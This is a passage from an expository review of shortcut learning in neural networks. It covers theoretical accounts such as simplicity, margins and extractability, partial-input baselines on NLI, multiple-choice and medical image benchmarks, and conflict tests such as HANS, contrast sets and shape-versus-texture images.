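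When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, an image network also relied too much on the larger shape, even if it was less predictive. In a version of Waterbirds where the bird was 99% predictive, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on conflict examples far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised that accuracy. Availability may therefore help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the object does.

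Hermann and colleagues also derive how a feature's predictivity and amplification trade off in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The network leans towards the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the amplification and μ rises with predictivity. For features that are 90% and 85% predictive, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive feature about 1.24 times as much as the other is enough to make the network favour it. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

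A second theorem states that linear networks have no such bias, which seems to contradict the two-weight model. The results probably differ because the classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data. Overlap makes some errors unavoidable, and the loss then has its minimum at one particular set of weights. Tripling a feature divides its best weight by three, so the score stays the same. In the two-weight model the classes are perfectly separated, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. With no minimum, the ratio of the weights depends on the path that training takes.

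### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Real training sets usually contain some conflict examples, which should discourage use of the shortcut but may not. When a linear model can fit every label, very long training with gradient descent brings its weights close to the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-weight model, using only the intended feature requires w₁ = 1, so the sum of squares is 1. Using both features, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, achieves the same margin with a sum of 0.1.

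If we add one conflict example, the margins w₁ + 3w₂ and w₁ − 3w₂ must both be at least 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But real inputs contain incidental details, such as an odd patch of pixels, that a model can use to memorise one example. Suppose a third feature equals 3y in the conflict example and zero in all the others. The table shows the max-margin weights in each case, scaled to whole numbers, and the scores they give when the label is +1.

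| Training data | Weights (intended : shortcut : third feature) | Score on an ordinary example | Score on a new conflict example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 1 : 3 | 10 | −8 |
| With one conflict example | 1 : 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With one conflict example that has a third feature | 5 : 3 : 6 | 14 | −4 |

In the last row, the model gets the training set's conflict example right, with a score of 5 − 9 + 18 = 14, but gets every new conflict example wrong.

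Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that this is how shortcuts survive in tasks where the intended feature determines the label. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was the intended feature, one was a shortcut ten times as large that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on a test set where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong.

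They also prove that a model with the same margin on every training example would rely only on the intended feature in this task, provided there are more examples than inputs. They therefore designed loss functions that penalise margins above a threshold. On Waterbirds, these raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. Large margins appear to be part of the problem on this dataset, but networks trained with these losses still misclassified about a fifth or more of the worst group.

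The model in Puli and colleagues' experiment had fewer weights than training examples. Memorising exceptions is easier for an over-parameterised model, which has more than enough weights to fit every training label. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while weighting the loss so that each group counted equally. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for the largest ones. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit every label.

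Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the Waterbirds table earlier, the background rule leaves 240 exceptions and the hypothetical bird rule leaves 384. They formalise this for a linear model with many noise inputs. The sum of the model's squared weights grows with the number of conflict examples if it uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses a noisier intended feature. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so the weighted loss pushes it towards the intended feature.

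Increasing model size was harmful only under certain conditions. In simulations with balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group. Without the weighting, models of every size did badly on CelebA and Waterbirds, so a small model avoids the shortcut only if something else in training increases the influence of the conflict examples.

### Extractability in pretrained language models

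A pretrained model already has many features in place when fine-tuning starts, so a feature's advantage depends partly on pretraining. Simple classifiers can decode detailed grammatical information from a language model's internal activity, yet the same model often relies on crude cues once fine-tuned. To explain this, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that two quantities predict whether a model will use a feature. The first is extractability, which is how easily a classifier can decode the feature after pretraining. The second is the evidence in the fine-tuning data, which is how often the shortcut appears without the intended feature.

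They measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to tell someone who has the model's internal representations which examples contain the feature. A small MDL means a classifier learned to detect the feature quickly. Extractability is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability, except that researchers can measure it in an existing model before fine-tuning.

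In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) extended the test to reinforcement learning, where a model produces text and receives a reward for it. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a target feature, and a negative continuation if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

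When the target and the shortcut always appeared together in training, the model earned more reward on prompts containing only one of them if the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was harder to extract, the model needed more training prompts containing only the shortcut. For three tasks of increasing difficulty, it did well on shortcut-only prompts once these made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, respectively. However, training on these prompts did not always lead the model to use the target. On most tasks, it still did poorly when the target appeared without the shortcut, a combination absent from the training data. The study is small and excluded runs where training had failed to produce a good policy, but the ordering matches what Lovering and colleagues' account predicts.

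The intended feature can also become easier to extract relative to the shortcut. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, another language model, on sentences that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. Only the versions pretrained on a large amount of text came to favour the grammatical rule.

### Where the accounts disagree

In all these accounts, features that are easy to learn have an advantage, and most of the accounts can apply to the same network. The network may learn a shortcut first because the shortcut is simple or available, leaving little gradient for learning the intended feature, and then memorise the few exceptions. The accounts make different predictions when one of these effects is absent.

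Simplicity, as Shah and colleagues define it, cannot explain the two-weight model or Puli and colleagues' experiment, because both features are linear in each case. Puli and colleagues add that a bias early in training does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. Memorisation cannot explain LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, because their network never trains on the same example twice.

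Shah and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the margin account. In their data, a network using all the features would have had a much larger margin than one using only the linear feature, yet the trained networks used only the linear one. Pezeshki and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Shah and colleagues measure the margin as a distance between inputs, whereas the theorems about gradient descent concern distances in the network's internal representation. A network can have a large margin in its internal representation even if its margin between inputs is small.

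Squared error can lead to shortcuts, as cross-entropy does, even though it penalises scores for being too high as well as too low and so does not reward ever-larger margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained with squared error on clustered data. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the final weight on the direction of cluster k is πₖ/(v + πₖ), where πₖ is the cluster's share of the examples and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83 and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. If v is zero, both get 1. The shortcut works in the larger clusters of a biased dataset, so it keeps more influence. Lim and colleagues conclude that the pull towards large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

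Theoretical papers do not yet agree on how the optimiser affects shortcut learning. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* derives that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the noise in small batches favours the intended features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that small-batch training can learn the shortcut first and suppress the intended rule, at least when conflict examples are very rare. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, a recent optimiser, in a two-layer linear network. In this network, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one by one, strongest first, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. This removes one form of simplicity bias, but earlier work cited in the paper suggests that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

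Researchers cannot yet use any of these accounts to predict which shortcut a network will learn from a new dataset. Simplicity and amplification are well defined in artificial data, where the researcher builds the features, but in a photograph the features and their sizes are not known in advance. Extractability comes closest to allowing such a prediction, but researchers still have to think of a feature before they can measure how extractable it is. The proofs mostly concern linear models, networks with one hidden layer or networks of unlimited width, so their application to large pretrained models rests on experiments.

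## Can a model score well with part of the input missing?

Researchers can sometimes detect a shortcut without first guessing which feature is behind it. They remove a part of the input that the task requires and check whether a model can still predict the labels. This test, the partial-input baseline, has four steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough to solve the task, such as an NLI hypothesis without its premise.
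2. Train a new model on that part alone, or give that part to an existing model in a prompt.
3. Compare its accuracy with chance, or with the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.
4. Compare it with the accuracy of a model that receives the full input.

A score above chance means the remaining part of the input carries information about the label. If z is the remaining part, the highest accuracy any model could reach is the average, over all examples, of the probability p(y | z) of the most likely label y. Real models usually score below this limit, so the test gives only a lower bound on how accurately the label can be predicted from the partial input.

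### Ten inference datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this test on ten NLI datasets. They trained InferSent, a recurrent network that was competitive on SNLI at the time, on the hypotheses alone. The table gives accuracies in per cent on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they used the development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Best full-input result in 2018 |
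|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 57.3 | 62.6 | none |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
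| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six datasets. The gains were largest on SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler classifier. Such cues can come from software as well as human writers. In FN+, software created hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those correctly labelled as not entailed. The model had apparently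 learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

The answer options alone should not be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave only the options to four open models of the time, the largest being Llama-2 70B. They used three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). They did no training, but each prompt included 5 to 25 demonstrations. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. Llama-2's best result was on HellaSwag, where it chose the right option 58.5% of the time, 33 points above the baseline. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag has correct answers written by people and wrong ones written by a model, so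 differences in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations. To check for memorised test questions, they gave the models each question with four identical or four blank options, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer. Scores rose slightly above the baseline in only one case. Next, they had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they had been comparing the options.

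In one experiment, language models were given only the answer options and asked to guess the missing question, then answer it. They did about as well as when they chose an option directly. In 43 ARC examples, Llama-2 wrote a question that one of the options answered and then chose the right option. In 42% of these, its question had the same meaning as the original. Some of the options-only score may therefore come from reconstructing the question, which takes more understanding than noticing that one option is longer.

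More recent models can still beat chance with part of the input missing. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 480 five-option text questions from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. When shown only the options, all nine models beat the 20% expected from guessing, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 42.9%. Pokrywka and colleagues point out that some questions just ask which statement is true, and that some options contain an error a well-informed reader can spot. On such questions, medical knowledge raises the options-only score even if the options contain no artefact.

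In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues found that models could often pick the right answer on popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. They recommended removing the options, which avoids this problem. The model instead writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer.

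### Image questions without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three general and three medical. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 without telling the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. These percentages include lucky guesses. A model that normally scores 80% on four-option questions would keep 31% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

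Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison, even though those models received the images. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model, Qwen 2.5, came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers in pretraining.

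In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of the input contributes. Their audit covers 7,706 questions from six medical datasets. The scores below are averages over 13 configurations of open models.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options | 29.7% |
| Options and image | 43.8% |
| Options and question text | 54.0% |
| Options, question text and image | 62.6% |

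Adding the image raises the score by 14 points when the model has only the answer options, but by 9 when it also has the question text. The image matters more on questions designed around it. Pokrywka and colleagues classed 140 of the Polish exam questions as depending mainly on an image. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 54% of these correctly without the image and 74% with it. On 146 other questions with images, it scored 81% without the image and 84% with it.

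Careful question design can bring text-only scores down to chance. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 test questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images. When a question asks for the disease, the wrong options are diseases of the same body region, and "no pathology seen" is always an option. Without the images, models scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions, as expected from guessing, and 2% to 10% on the open-ended ones. On two older radiology datasets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the same models scored 11.5% to 33% without the images.

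Butsanets and colleagues tested existing models, which is not enough to support their conclusion that their dataset is free of linguistic shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues' small model did so well on ReXVQA because it had trained on the text of that dataset, and similar training might reveal patterns in Butsanets and colleagues' dataset too.

### Swapping the image instead of removing it

How much accuracy drops when an image is removed depends partly on how the model responds to the missing image. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points for GPT-4o, but by only 2.4 to 8.5 points for Gemini 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest evidence of reliance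 on images. But they also report that the drop came largely from refusals to answer, which are weak evidence of how GPT-4o uses an image when it has one. Prompt wording also affects scores, which fell markedly when Asadi and colleagues told a model to guess without the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the question and substituting another patient's X-ray. They audited eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. The new X-ray had the same correct answer as the original in one test and the opposite answer in another. A system that looks for the finding should keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second.

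The table shows six of the systems. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that require the image. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The last two columns give the share of originally correct answers that changed.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | Changed, same-answer swap | Changed, opposite-answer swap |
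|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small changed its answers about equally often after both swaps, so it was not following the finding. The top three systems used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. Even the answers that changed may not have depended on the finding, since X-rays from different patients also differ in things like medical devices.

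Removing the image would not easily have distinguished these systems. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the top three systems either answered "no" to each question about a finding or did not answer it. Their accuracy then reflected only how many of the questions they answered had "no" as the correct answer.

The mix of correct answers also affects comparisons with radiologists. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another set of 80 cases, where the finding was always present, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes". A system that beats radiologists on a benchmark, as the text-only model did on ReXVQA, may therefore just fit the benchmark's pattern of answers better.

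Swapping the image has a much larger effect outside medicine. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. This lowered four small models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models can evidently use images, so the weak effect in medicine must have more to do with the medical questions or the difficulty of reading medical images.

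### Metadata and agents that do nothing

A partial-input baseline can also use information unrelated to the content. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. The real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that Verma trained on the "subject" field alone achieved a perfect F1 score of 1.000, because real articles carry the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews" and fake ones carry six others.

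Removing the obvious cues made little difference. Verma removed duplicates, the subject field and the agency's name, which appeared in 99% of real articles and almost no fake ones. F1 fell from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left it at 0.926. The remaining cues, such as attribution phrases in the agency's reports and image credits on the fake news sites, were spread across the publishers' house styles.

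This style was little help on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, where Verma's three models had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance. The LIAR statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so length and genre may explain part of the failure. Using a larger model did not prevent a drop in performance on topics absent from the training data. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 5.2 points for a simple linear classifier and 12.9 points for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model.

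For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the equivalent baseline is an agent that takes no action. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of the benchmark's requests were deliberately impossible, and it counted an empty response to them as a success.

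### Training on the test set

Brown, Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmark designers should look for these patterns before releasing a benchmark, and that the best way is to train on the test set. Developers normally avoid this because it inflates a model's score, but here the aim is to find patterns in the test questions that reveal the answers. The designers divide the questions into several parts and fine-tune a language model on the text and answers of all parts but one. They test it on the remaining part, then repeat this until every part has been left out once.

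Each question then has a prediction made without the image by a model that never trained on that question. If the model is confidently right, the question probably contains a cue. Designers can remove the questions with the strongest cues and repeat the test, since each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. Brown and colleagues found such patterns in all four image and video benchmarks they examined.

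Filtering can also create problems. Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired questions to select 1,000 that are hard to answer without the image. Text-only accuracy on these is 5.2%, far below the 20% expected from guessing on five-option questions. The models may have declined to answer, but the selection may also have favoured questions whose text points to a wrong option. The text would then still be informative, because a model could use it to rule out that option. Accuracy with the full input is also low, at 26.6%, and Wang and colleagues call the subset "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

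### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

Some shortcuts exist only in the relation between two parts of the input. In SNLI, a hypothesis that only repeats words from its premise is probably entailed, but a hypothesis-only model cannot use this cue because it has no access to the premise. Similarly, suppose each example shows two randomly coloured squares, and the label is "yes" whenever the colours match. Neither square alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it.

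A dataset can contain artefacts even when partial-input models fail on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019), using artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input model could detect. They also found such patterns in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model given a few simple cues from the premise could solve 15% of the examples previously classed as "hard".

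A low score may also mean that the model was too weak to find the cue. On DPR, in the table of NLI datasets, neither the hypothesis-only model nor the best model with the full input did better than chance, so the hypothesis-only result is poor evidence that DPR is free of artefacts.

### Why a high score does not convict a model

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the image and 70% without it. These scores don't show how much the model uses the image when it has one. It may use the image for only a few questions, or it may use every image it is given and rely on the text alone when there is none. Asadi and colleagues describe the accuracy without images as the "non-visual component" of a model's performance, but it only measures how well the model can answer from the text alone.

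In 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger edited the premises of NLI examples to test whether RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a dataset with strong hypothesis cues, could override the answer that the hypothesis suggested. On 600 such examples, they found that the model could still use the premise despite the artefacts in its training data.

To show that a full-input model depends on a cue, researchers need to change the cue and keep the rest of the question the same. Wang and colleagues took 306 medical questions whose correct option was noticeably longer than the others and edited the options to reduce the difference, without changing the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often, as would be expected if they had been using length, although the edits may also have made those options more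 plausible. In a similar experiment with arrows and other marks on images, some models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them.

A model may also do well on partial input because it has learned facts about the world. The hypothesis-only model's best result relative to full-input models was on SPR, which includes hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can judge these without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that this is a form of language understanding, but they want NLI to test whether a conclusion follows from a particular text. In one of the Italian exam questions, GPT-4o correctly identified a harmless skin growth from a written description of its size, colour and texture. A doctor might have done the same, so such a question can test medical knowledge fairly while being a poor test of reading images.

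## What happens when the shortcut and the task disagree?

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains a shortcut. To find out whether a particular model uses it, researchers test the model on conflict examples, such as the two smallest groups in Waterbirds. In language tasks, researchers usually have to write these examples because existing datasets contain few of them.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models label a hypothesis as entailed if it repeats words from its premise. They built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three versions of this rule.

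| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

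Each rule is a special case of the one above it. The MultiNLI training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 may not prevent a model from learning the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify those 133 correctly by using a second shortcut based on negation.

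McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student". When an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear in MultiNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

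They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes the words in sequence; SPINN, which uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar; and BERT. The table gives accuracies in per cent. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI test | Overlap rule right | Subsequence rule right | Constituent rule right | Overlap rule wrong | Subsequence rule wrong | Constituent rule wrong |
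|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models answered "entailment" for almost all the conflict examples, whereas mere confusion should have produced scores closer to 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Earlier research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues conclude that MultiNLI had not taught it to use this knowledge for inference.

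The HANS examples are harder than ordinary NLI examples, but that does not explain the pattern of errors. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, with similar accuracy on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

Later results are similar. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the conflict examples for lexical overlap. An overall HANS score can hide this failure because half of the pairs are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) nearly did this, answering "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, scored 52.3% overall in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). That score could come from relying on overlap or from guessing, and only separate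 scores for the two labels would show which.

### One hundred runs of the same model

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MultiNLI examples. On the HANS conflict examples for lexical overlap, they scored anywhere from 5% to 55%, and on the subject-object swaps from 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Because the scores vary so much, a HANS score from a single run is weak evidence about the training procedure.

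Some failures hardly varied between runs. No run scored above 14% on examples where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer, or above 4% on passive pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". These shared failures probably come from something common to all the runs, such as the training data, while performance on the swaps depended partly on chance.

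The runs that did well on lexical overlap also differ from the others in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A model in one basin is therefore unlikely to move to the other through more training of the same kind.

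### Turning an argument around

HANS tests for rules that its designers had already described. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a way to neutralise many cues at once without listing them. In the dataset they studied, each question gives a claim and a reason, and a model chooses which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, one question claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

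BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. This was surprising, because the dataset has only 1,210 training examples and the questions often require outside knowledge, such as what a monopoly is. But some words in the warrants were cues to the correct answer. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Other words were cues too, and BERT scored up to 71% when given only the warrants.

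Each wrong warrant in the dataset was written to support the opposite of the claim, so when Niven and Kao negated the claim, the wrong warrant became the right one. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Their new test set contains both versions of every question, so each warrant is right once and wrong once. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%.

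BERT, still trained on the original questions, averaged 50% on this set, and its best run scored 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That conclusion is fair for BERT trained on this dataset, but the result does not show what BERT could learn from better data. Training on mirrored questions raised its score above chance, though Niven and Kao attribute this to other cues that combine words from the claim and the warrant.

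### Contrast sets

Few datasets can be mirrored this way, but experts can edit test examples by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's creators make small changes to its test examples that usually change the right answer. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits keep most of the original wording, including any artefacts in it, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its first answer.

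They score models by contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. One of their sets comes from NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Suppose a model only checks whether the animal named in the sentence appears in the photographs. The table shows how this model would do on four versions of the sentence, with the photographs unchanged.

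| What the sentence describes in one photograph | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two chow dogs face to face, alike in colour and pose | True | True |
| The same, but with cats | False | False |
| The same, but with three dogs | False | True |
| The same, but with dogs of different colours | False | True |

This model gets two of the four versions right, including the original, but its consistency on the set is zero. Gardner and colleagues also replaced photographs, which can make an unchanged sentence false.

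The researchers created contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited examples, and consistency was 39.0%. On IMDb film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and its consistency was 77.8%. The edits did not make the task much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits took the tests themselves, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

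Unrelated errors also lower a consistency score, so a low score alone is not evidence of a shortcut. Each IMDb set has one original and one edited review. A model with 93.8% accuracy on the originals and 84.2% on the edited reviews would get both right about 79% of the time if its errors were independent, close to the measured consistency of 77.8%.

A grammar parser had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones. If its errors were independent, it would have got both sentences in a pair right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues explain that the parser almost always chose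 the same word regardless of what came after "with", so it was usually right about only one sentence in each pair.

### Shape against texture

The best-known conflict test for images comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It was designed to show whether convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, recognise objects by their shape or by surface patterns such as fur.

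The researchers first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which keep the shape and remove most of the texture. The networks did much worse than people but had not been trained on such pictures, so unfamiliarity might have caused the failures. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which redraws one image with the visual texture of another, to produce images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly when presented separately.

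Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Training ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by those of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%, so the training data had a large effect on which cue the network used.

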